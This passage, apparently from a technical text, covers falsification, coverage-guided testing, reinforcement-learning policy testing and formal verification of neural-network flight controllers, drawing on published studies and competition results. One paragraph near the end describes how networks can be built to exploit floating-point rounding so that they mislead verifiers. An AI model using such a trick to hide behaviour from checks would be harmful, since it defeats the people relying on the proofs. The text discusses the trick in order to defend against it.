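
The three-neuron controller can show the difference if it flies a very simple aircraft. On its input scale, 0 means the nose is falling at 4 degrees per second and 1 means it is rising at 6 degrees per second, so 0.4 means the nose is steady. Each command u changes the scaled pitch rate by 0.5·u before the next reading. The aircraft starts at 0.4 and the pilot asks for 0.4, so the correct command is 0.

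In the first run below, the controller makes one large mistake, a command of 0.4, and then behaves correctly. In the second run, every command is too high by 0.02.

| Reading | Pitch rate after one command wrong by 0.4 | Pitch rate with every command wrong by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.415 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.4175 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.41875 |

In the first run, feedback halves the error at every step, so at 80 updates a second the nose tilts by about 0.05 degrees in total. In the second run, the pitch rate settles at 0.42, so the nose rises by 0.2 degrees per second. The loop doesn't measure the pitch angle, so after a minute the nose is about 12 degrees too high. A tester who checked single commands with a tolerance of 0.05 would reject the harmless controller and accept the one that drifts.

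The plant matters just as much. If each command changed the pitch rate by 2.5·u, an error of 0.04 would become −0.06, then 0.09, then −0.135. The aircraft would swing more and more widely even though the network gave the commands its designers intended.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario that makes the closed loop break a requirement. A pass or fail result gives the search little guidance because it does not distinguish a dive that ends 10 feet above the ground from one that ends 1,000 feet above it, although the first is closer to failure. Engineers therefore write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and calculate each run's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement. A negative margin means the run breaks the requirement.

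The simplest STL statement says that some quantity h is at least zero. Larger statements use "not", "and", G[a,b] ("at every moment from a to b seconds from now") and F[a,b] ("at some moment from a to b seconds from now"). Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for the robustness ρ:

ρ(h ≥ 0) = h

ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)

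ρ(A and B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)

ρ(G[a,b] A) = the smallest value of ρ(A) in the window

ρ(F[a,b] A) = the largest value of ρ(A) in the window

A yearly competition for falsification tools includes a simulated F-16 that starts in a steep dive and has to pull out by itself. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, give its requirement as G[0,15] (altitude > 0). Here are two invented runs of that kind, with altitudes in feet:

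| Time in seconds | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1,000 | 620 | 310 | 140 | 180 | 420 |
| Run B | 1,000 | 560 | 190 | −30 | −10 | 210 |

The robustness is the lowest altitude in the window, so it is 140 for run A and −30 for run B, which hits the ground. Suppose the aircraft must also climb back to 400 feet at some time between 10 and 15 seconds. In that window, run A has one reading 220 feet below 400 and one 20 feet above it. F takes the larger margin, 20, so the two requirements together have a robustness of min(140, 20) = 20. Because the readings are three seconds apart, the true lowest altitude may occur between two of them.

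Combining margins measured in different units can distort the search. If the tester adds the limit |u| ≤ 1 and the largest command in run A is 0.7, that margin is 0.3 and the combined robustness drops from 20 to 0.3. The search will then focus on reducing the command margin and ignore the ground margin. Dividing each margin by a typical value for its quantity reduces this problem. ForeSee, one of the competition's tools, scores only some parts of the formula by margin, treats the others as pass or fail, and searches for the most useful choice of parts to score by margin.

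The time window also needs to be chosen carefully. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. In one of their runs, the car peaks at 119.6 within the window and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but the run still passes with a robustness of +0.42.

### Minimising the margin

The tester next reduces each scenario to a short list of numbers. For the F-16, these are the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. For the car, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by a smooth curve. Because the throttle settings are more than eight seconds apart, the search cannot find a failure that needs two quick presses of the pedal.

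The search then simulates a scenario, calculates its robustness, and uses the result to choose the next scenario, repeating until the robustness falls below zero or the budget runs out. In hill climbing, the simplest version, the program changes the scenario slightly and keeps the change if the robustness falls. If run A began with a roll of 40 degrees and run B with 45, the program would move from A to B and stop there, because B fails. The "smaller of" and "larger of" rules put kinks in the robustness and often give it several local minima, so hill climbing can get stuck. Other tools accept some changes that raise the robustness, or fit a fast approximate model (a surrogate) to the runs so far and search that instead.

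No method performs best on every system. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on systems with neural-network controllers, and the algorithms failed to find violations in several of the systems. The competition gives a more recent comparison. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each, and an organiser checks that the submitted scenarios break the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare these results with those of their own tool, LLM-Falsifier. It gives a language model (OpenAI's gpt-5-mini) the requirement, the signal names and the last ten results, and the model proposes the next scenario. They allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts.

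| Requirement | Random scenarios | Best 2025 competition tool | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitating magnet settles near its target (neural network) | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Levitating magnet, combined position requirement (neural network) | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser keeps its pressure (recurrent neural network) | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |
| F-16 stays above the ground (conventional controller) | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

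Random scenarios found a failure in every attempt for 12 of the 21 requirements and in no attempt for six. The best competition tool for each requirement found one in every attempt. In the four rows above, that tool was FReaK. It fits a surrogate model with linear dynamics, computes which states the surrogate can reach, and picks the least robust path for the next simulation of the original model.

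LLM-Falsifier ranked first or joint first on 14 requirements, and on six of them its first guess was right every time. One can guess from the signal names "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle breaks a speed limit. But signal names give no clue to where a trained network is weak, which may be why the tool did worse than random sampling on the first magnet requirement.

These are also familiar problems with known failures. The ATheNA team wrote extra guidance for each requirement by reverse-engineering the model. For the F-16, this guidance pushes the initial roll to the maximum, which suggests the failure is near the edge of the permitted range, where random samples seldom fall. Someone testing a new aircraft wouldn't have that knowledge.

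### Coverage over time

Robustness depends only on what the plant does, so a search guided by it can keep trying one kind of manoeuvre and leave most of the network's behaviour untested. *FalsifAI*, by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, adds neuron coverage to the search, using eight criteria designed for networks that run repeatedly. Two apply neuron coverage and top-k coverage to single instants. Two more require a neuron to stay active, or in the top k, for a minimum time. The other four require a neuron's output to rise or fall by a given amount within an interval, or to increase or decrease steadily.

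Time-aware coverage can distinguish the two short runs at the start of this section. Both activate only h2, so ordinary neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is one third for each. In the first run, h2 jumps from 0 to 0.2 and then decays. In the second, it rises slowly towards 0.02 and stays there. A criterion that requires a rise of more than 0.15 counts h2 as covered only in the first run, while one that requires an output above 0.01 for ten readings in a row counts it only in the second. The tester still needs the requirement to know that the second run is the dangerous one.

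FalsifAI's outer loop looks for scenarios that raise coverage, and its inner loop starts from each of these and minimises robustness in the usual way (Lyu, 2023, *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*). Zhang and colleagues tried it on 18 network controllers for three systems, with six requirements. FalsifAI clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo, two standard falsification tools.

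A version that spread its scenarios over the input space, without using information about neurons, was harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their criteria guide the search better overall, but that FalsifAI did not always beat this version. Some of FalsifAI's advantage over the standard tools probably comes simply from exploring more widely.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

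Testing a controller trained by reinforcement learning, called a policy, usually means choosing a starting situation, running the policy to the end of the episode, and checking whether it failed. The training reward can guide the search, since low rewards often occur near failures.

MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that Pang and colleagues published in 2022, favours starting situations where a small random change makes a large difference to the total reward. It keeps an altered situation if the reward falls or if the situation leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. The second criterion is a form of coverage. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the program and gave each method 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks, including the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Fuzzing found more failures than random testing on six of the seven. But a version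 without the coverage criterion found at least as many failures as full MDPFuzz on every task, and 175% more on ACAS Xu.

The original study reported that coverage helped, but Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in its code. In one task, the program stored the state at the end of each run instead of the start, so later tests began from states where the policy had already failed or finished.

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) instead measured the average number of tests before the first failure. They chose well-trained policies that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. In the table below, quality-diversity search is a genetic method that alters earlier test cases and keeps a varied collection of the results. CureFuzz is another fuzzer, guided by curiosity about new states.

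| Policy | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality-diversity search | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 | 70 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid robot | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 | 525 |

Random testing beat all three reward-guided methods on the first two tasks, even though the counts for the two fuzzers appear to leave out 2,000 preparatory runs. Lin and colleagues attribute random testing's advantage to the rewards. On the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward gives no information about where failures are. On the landing task, some safe landings earn low rewards, which misdirect the search. On the valley task, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz finds one quickly.

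Their own method, Prior Random Testing, does not use the reward. It spreads tests evenly but starts where an engineer expects the task to be hardest, such as the edges of the range. If earlier tests on a scale from 0 to 1 lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next goes near 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while the middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest.

The two studies are compatible. Once a guided search has found one failure, it can search nearby for more, which raises the total over 5,000 tests but doesn't shorten the wait for the first. For a controller that rarely fails, that wait is likely to matter more than the total.

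When each simulation is expensive, the tester can use records from training. INDAGO trains a small network on the training log to predict which starting situations fail, then uses a genetic algorithm or hill climbing to look for situations with a high predicted risk. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, replaced this predictor with a world model, a network that learns to imagine the whole episode step by step, including the policy's actions. The score for a starting situation c is

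s(c) = average over imagined episodes of Σ_t (probability that the episode ends at step t) × (predicted chance that this ending is a failure)

Suppose an imagined episode has a 10% chance of ending at the first step, 45% at the second and 45% at the third, and the predicted failure chances at those steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Its score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.225. The program sends the highest-scoring situations to the real simulator.

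With 50 simulator runs per method, the best DreamTest combination found on average 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 with a humanoid robot and 12.2 in a driving task. The best combination of an older predictor and a search found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference on the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid. The 50 runs do not include the episodes in the training logs, which numbered between about 5,000 and 12,000. A developer who kept the log needs no extra runs to get this information, but an outside assessor may not have it.

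Another method starts the search near the decisions that most affect the outcome. In most states of a flight, several different commands lead to similar results, but in a few, such as the last second in which a dive is recoverable, the choice of command decides the outcome. A tester can save the simulator's state just before such a moment and run many variations from there, instead of simulating the flight from the start each time. The closed loop must be able to reach the saved state, or any failure found from it may be irrelevant.

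Mutation testing checks how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester makes altered copies of the controller, called mutants, and the score is the percentage of them that fail at least one test. The three-neuron controller with a last weight of 1.2 is one mutant, and a set of tests that doesn't detect it is too weak. If the weight changes to 0.6, the command never exceeds 1, so no test of that limit can detect the mutant. A score below 100% therefore does not always mean that the tests are poor.

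### When the search finds nothing

In the competition, ten attempts with random scenarios, totaling up to 15,000 simulations, found no failure of the steam condenser. FReaK found one in about 45 simulations. An unsuccessful search shows only that this program, with this budget and this way of describing scenarios, did not find a failure. The zero-failure bound from the previous section does not apply after a guided search, because it requires independent scenarios drawn from expected use. Ruling out failures requires a proof, for example by computing a set that contains every state the loop can reach.

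An unsuccessful search still provides some evidence if the same program can find faults that the tester has planted. Mutants are useful for this check. If the search detects 48 out of 50 harmful mutants and finds nothing wrong with the real controller, the assessor at least knows that the search can detect faults of that kind.

### From failures to a failure rate

A search looks for trouble on purpose, so the share of its runs that fail says little about how often the controller will fail in service. If the tester knows how likely the search was to pick each scenario, reweighting can correct for this:

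failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(s) / q(s), summed over the runs that failed

Here n is the number of runs, p(s) is the probability of scenario s in real use, and q(s) is its probability in the search. Suppose a tail surface jams on one flight in 10,000, but the tester jams it in half of 1,000 simulations. The controller fails in 100 of the 500 jammed runs and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 10%. Each failed run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the corrected estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or two failures per 100,000 flights.

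After 500 ordinary flights without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. Failure rates are also hard to estimate from hill climbing or genetic search, because each scenario depends on the results of earlier ones and the program usually keeps no record of q. Testers can use such a search to find the dangerous region, then sample that region separately with known probabilities.

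Repeated failures also inflate the count. In the driving task, one combination of DreamTest and a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures already in the training log, because the search had started from those failures and barely changed their settings. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures whose settings, rounded to four decimal places, differed from those of every logged failure.

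That rule counts a road as new even after a tiny change, so they also grouped the failures by how the vehicle behaved. The genetic search's remaining 3.8 failures fell into 1.1 groups on average, while ranking fresh roads by score gave 12.2 failures in 4.8 groups. The number of groups depends on how finely one divides the failures, and two failures in the same group may still have different causes.

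Some failures are unavoidable. For example, no controller can save an aircraft that starts 50 feet up in a vertical dive. Lin and colleagues therefore checked that a capable policy could solve the hardest situations in their range before they attributed failures to the policy.

### When the simulator is wrong

Surrogates and world models make errors, but the tester finds many of them by running the chosen scenarios in the full simulator. ARIsTEO, another competition tool, improves its surrogate using false alarms, which are predicted failures that don't occur in the full simulator. The full simulator needs a similar check against the real machine, but reproducing failures there is dangerous.

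A small modelling error can hide a failure. Suppose that at high speed each command changes the simple aircraft's pitch rate by u instead of 0.5·u, and a gust adds an error of 0.1. In a simulator that carries out commands immediately, the controller removes the error in one step. If the real aircraft responds one control cycle late, the error goes 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and continues to oscillate. No search in that simulator could find this oscillation. A simulator with too long a delay can also show failures that the real aircraft doesn't have. With a delay of two cycles, the oscillation would grow until the simulated aircraft went out of control.

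Testers can let the search vary doubtful properties of the simulator along with the rest of the scenario, as the F-15 plan does with its delay of 0 to 4 cycles. A failure that appears at every plausible delay deserves more attention than one that needs a delay of exactly four cycles. Testers can also repeat each failure on a more accurate test bed, but a failure cannot always be reproduced even on the original one. Mazouni and Gotlieb knew of no way to control all the randomness in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, so a scenario that fails once may pass the next time.

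### Old failures and new weights

A collection of failures also goes out of date when the controller changes. Xu and colleagues reran situations from the training logs with the finished policies. In the parking task, the log recorded 132 failures, but at least 71 of those situations no longer caused one. Another 20 situations that had been safe now caused failures. Earlier studies had treated the logged labels as correct.

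*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods produce tests tailored to one policy, and that the tests' relevance to other policies is unclear. It proposes running candidate tests on a set of policies and keeping a varied selection based on their difficulty. If developers retrain a controller every few months, it is sensible to start with such a suite and then run a new search on each version. If a controller learns during operation, the search has to let its weights change during each simulation.

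## Proving properties of a controller whose weights are fixed

A proof can rule out failures because it covers every input in a range. Some proofs concern only the network's output, which is the easier problem, and others also cover the plant's behavior.

### Bounding the output of a network

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. It starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. The table shows this calculation for the three-neuron controller, with both inputs in the same range.

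| | Inputs from 0 to 0.5 | Inputs from 0 to 1 | Inputs from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Calculated range of u | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | −2 to 3.5 |
| True range of u | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

In the first column, the calculation proves |u| ≤ 1 for every input between 0 and 0.5. In the second column, the requirement also holds, but the calculation fails to prove it because it adds the largest value of h1 to the largest value of h3. These can't occur together, since h1 reaches 1 only at (1, 0), where h3 is zero. In the third column, the requirement is false because the input (2, 0) gives a command of 2.5.

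When the bounds are too loose, a verifier splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU neuron is active (its sum is positive) or inactive. Once a neuron's state is fixed, its output is a linear function of its inputs. The controller's command is x1 − x2 if x1 + x2 is at most 1, and 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.5 otherwise. Both formulas stay in the range from −1 to 1 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. With the faulty last weight of 1.2, the second formula becomes 2.2·x1 + 0.2·x2 − 1.2. This reaches 1.2 at (1, 1), so the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. Several test sets in earlier sections reached full coverage but missed this counterexample.

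A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and for 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore try to get as far as possible without splitting, and the best ones use linear bounds instead of intervals. If a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for h1 and h3, and the fact that h2 is at least zero, gives

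u ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + 0.5·(x1 + x2)/2 = 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 1.25

This improves on 1.5 because the formula records which inputs raise which neurons. Splitting h3 into two cases then lowers the bound to 1. If h3 is inactive, u ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1. If it is active, the bound simplifies to u ≤ x1 ≤ 1. The interval calculation had already given the lower limit of −1. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

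A verifier can also split the input range into smaller boxes, but with plain intervals that would never finish this proof. The command is exactly 1 at (1, 0), and a box of side d in that corner gives an upper bound of 1 + 0.5·d, which is above 1 for any d > 0. Requirements that hold with a margin are much easier to prove.

### ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 prototype networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system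 advises the one with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove ten requirements for these networks. Their solver searches for an input that breaks a requirement, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear constraints. It starts with values that may violate some constraints, including the ReLU relations, and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the requirement, so the requirement holds.

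| Requirement | Networks proved | Refuted | Out of time | Hours for finished searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| No "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two requirements) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
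| Consistent advice in a particular region (six requirements, one network each) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The finished searches took about ten days of computing in total. Handling networks of this size was a large advance, since earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simpler queries to five existing solvers, with four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, while the best of the five solvers answered three. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. On ACAS Xu, though, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

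The engineers decided that 35 of the 36 refutations, those in the second row, were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The requirement had been too strict. The refutation in the last row was a real disagreement between a network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

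### What current verifiers can do

The annual competition VNN-COMP still uses these networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. Three of them resolved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, proving 139 and refuting 47, within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 queries in one to three seconds, excluding start-up time. Those queries appear to test the first requirement in the table above, on which Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per proof. Some of the speedup comes from graphics processors.

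The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and adjusts the slopes of its lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. In the main part of the competition, it proved 1,982 queries and refuted 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code.

A network's size alone no longer determines whether a proof is possible. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but no tool answered more than 38 of 60 queries about much smaller classifiers that the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty. The number of neurons that can be either active or inactive within the input range and the margin by which the network meets the requirement matter more. One set of 120 queries came from ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing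 the function it computes. The two leading tools answered all of them, and PyRAT answered 94.

An assessor also has to ask whether the verifier is right. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 tools lost points for an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, while Vibecheck and PyRAT never did. These totals do not separate false proofs, which could let a dangerous controller through, from false alarms. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out each proof so that a separate program can check it. Until then, running two unrelated verifiers is a sensible precaution.

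The queries for each network are also a matter of choice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers published the final queries. Someone verifying a single controller can spend days tuning a tool to it, so competition results may understate what a tool can achieve on one network.

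### Following the closed loop

The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advice the networks give, so they don't show that two aircraft will stay apart. To prove that, a verifier has to calculate the reachable set, which is every state the closed loop can enter from the given starting states. The verifier bounds the commands the network can give across all the starting states, then calculates a set containing every motion the plant could make under those commands until the next reading. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the requirement holds for the period covered.

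The enclosures are usually somewhat too large, and in a loop the excess from each step carries into the next. In the simple aircraft from the previous section, the scaled pitch rate changes by 0.5·u at each step. Suppose the pilot asks for a pitch rate of 0.4 and the initial rate is between 0.3 and 0.5, which is within one degree per second of the steady value.

| Reading | True range of pitch rate | Range from interval arithmetic |
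|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.375 to 0.425 | 0.175 to 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.388 to 0.413 | 0.063 to 0.744 |
| 4 | 0.394 to 0.406 | −0.109 to 0.948 |

The true range halves at every step, while the calculated one grows by about half. After four readings, or 0.05 seconds at 80 updates a second, the calculated range extends below the bottom of the pitch-rate scale. This happens because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that a high pitch rate always comes with a nose-down command. In this range the command is 0.4 − y, where y is the pitch rate, so the next pitch rate is y + 0.5·(0.4 − y) = 0.2 + 0.5·y. Calculating with that formula gives the true range. Practical tools carry similar formulas from step to step, as polynomials with an added error term. The error terms still grow, so the tools often divide the starting set into smaller pieces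 and follow each one separately.

### What the closed-loop tools have solved

The ARCH competition, whose falsification results appear in the previous section, also has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives four tools' results on 12 problems. In the table, "proved" and "refuted" mean that at least one tool reached that result.

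| System | Numbers describing the state | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved |
| VerticalCAS, with the pilot's response | 3, plus the previous advice | 10 steps of 1 s | Depends on the starting climb rate and the pilot |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Simple model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Proved for one controller, refuted for the other |
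| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proved |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved |
| Simple aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Refuted |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved |

These controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the periods are short. The tool CORA completed the quadrotor proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

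For the pole on a cart, CORA proved that the controller balances the pole from a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each of the four dimensions, so the proof covers only about 2.6% of the original volume. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so the verifier has to bound the network's output 500 times, and the overestimate grows each time. The docking spacecraft is difficult to verify because the requirement is a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance.

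The choice of training method can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller for the robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and just over two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. A developer who expects to need a proof has reason to consider verification time when choosing a training method.

Sasaki and colleagues reused all 12 problems from 2025, and the four tools solved essentially the same ones as before. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on one double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Verification has advanced faster for networks on their own than for closed loops, which matters because most requirements for a controller concern the plant.

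### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set covers only a few seconds of a flight that lasts hours, but a barrier function can cover unlimited time. It assigns each state a number that is at least zero for every permitted starting state and negative for every unsafe one. The developer then proves that a state with a number of zero or more always leads to another such state, so the loop can never become unsafe. For the simple aircraft, B = 0.1 − |y − 0.4| works if the pitch rate y must stay between 0.3 and 0.5. One step takes any pitch rate in that range to a value between 0.35 and 0.45, so the pitch rate stays within the range at every later step.

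A Lyapunov function proves that the loop also settles. It must be zero at the target, be positive everywhere else, and fall at every step. Let e be the pitch-rate error, y − 0.4, and let V = e². For pitch rates up to 0.6, each step halves the error, so V falls to a quarter. Above 0.6, h3 becomes active and the next error is 0.75·e − 0.05, which is positive and smaller than e. V therefore falls from every starting point between 0 and 1, and the pitch rate approaches its target.

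For more complicated plants, such a function is hard to guess, so developers train a second network to serve as V or B. Training makes the conditions likely to hold but doesn't guarantee them, so a verifier then checks them for every state in a region. An ordinary network verifier can do this if developers combine the controller, a model of the plant and the learned function into one large network. They can use any counterexamples it finds for further training.

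VNN-COMP includes two sets of such problems. One, called cersyve, has learned safety functions for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. The other set concerns a learned Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 refutations, and no other tool proved any. Each query covers only a ring of states where V lies between two values, so a claim about the whole region needs proofs for enough rings to fill it. The plant in these quadrotor problems is a small ReLU network that α,β-CROWN's developers trained to imitate the equations of motion. The proofs apply to that network. Extending them to the equations would require a separate bound on the network's error, and extending them to a real quadrotor would require more.

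### What a proof leaves open

Every closed-loop proof depends on the plant model. If the simple aircraft responded five times as strongly to each command, as in the unstable example in the previous section, V would more than double at each step, although any proof about the network's output would still hold.

The model may also include people. In the VerticalCAS problem, another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot follows the system's advice by choosing one of several accelerations. If the pilot's aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second and the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, both tools find a violation. Timing can also affect the result. The tool immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead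 of at fixed intervals, and under that assumption the single pendulum fails the requirement that the other three tools proved.

The proofs for the simple aircraft also rest on the assumption that the gyroscope's reading is the true pitch rate. A gyroscope that reads 0.02 too low would cause the same slow drift as the constant command error in the previous section. If the range of sensor errors is known, a verifier can allow for them by adding that range to the inputs.

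Most proofs also treat the network as a formula in exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 instead of 1 in single precision, a common format for network weights, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Rounding also makes results depend on the order of additions, which parallel hardware may change from run to run. Suppose someone altered the three-neuron controller to add 2²⁴ to its command and then subtract it again. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would treat the altered controller as equivalent to the original, but on the aircraft a command of 0.4 would become 0. Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks that behave differently depending on the computer that runs them, and misled every verifier they tested.

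Those networks were deliberately sabotaged, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters in ordinary ones. He tested three image classifiers with a verifier that guarantees the same answer for every image within a set distance of a given image. For the classifiers as trained, he found violations only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none between test images at the usual distances. He then added a large constant inside one classifier and cancelled it at the output. Its accuracy barely changed, but 24 of its 9,549 guarantees (0.25%) were false. For another classifier altered in the same way, 7.9% were false.

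Rounding therefore poses little risk to an honest developer whose proof leaves a margin, but the developer should calculate that margin instead of assuming it. To do this, Murray separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs and adds that bound to the requirement. The three-neuron controller has no margin, since its command reaches exactly 1. VNN-COMP also has borderline cases. On 50 cruise-control queries, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck reported counterexamples to 17, so they disagreed on at least one. Neither tool lost points, probably because the rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the requirement by up to 0.0001 but don't count it against another tool's proof.

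Finally, the requirement may be wrong or incomplete. The 35 ACAS Xu refutations came from a requirement that was too strict. A requirement that is too weak is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. For example, a controller that always outputs a command of zero satisfies |u| ≤ 1 for every input but cannot fly the aircraft.

### When the weights change

A proof applies to one set of weights. When the last weight of the three-neuron controller moves from 0.5 to 1.2, the requirement |u| ≤ 1 becomes false, so its proof no longer holds. The Lyapunov function happens to remain valid, but confirming this requires redoing the calculation. For pitch rates above 0.6, the next error is now 1.1·e − 0.12, which is still smaller than e everywhere on the scale.

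Developers can run the verifier again after retraining a controller, but not after every update in flight. On the second F-15 design, a two-second proof would be 160 updates out of date when it finished. Proof time is also hard to predict, because a change in the weights can make a proof harder without changing the network's behaviour, as ReluSplitter's networks show.

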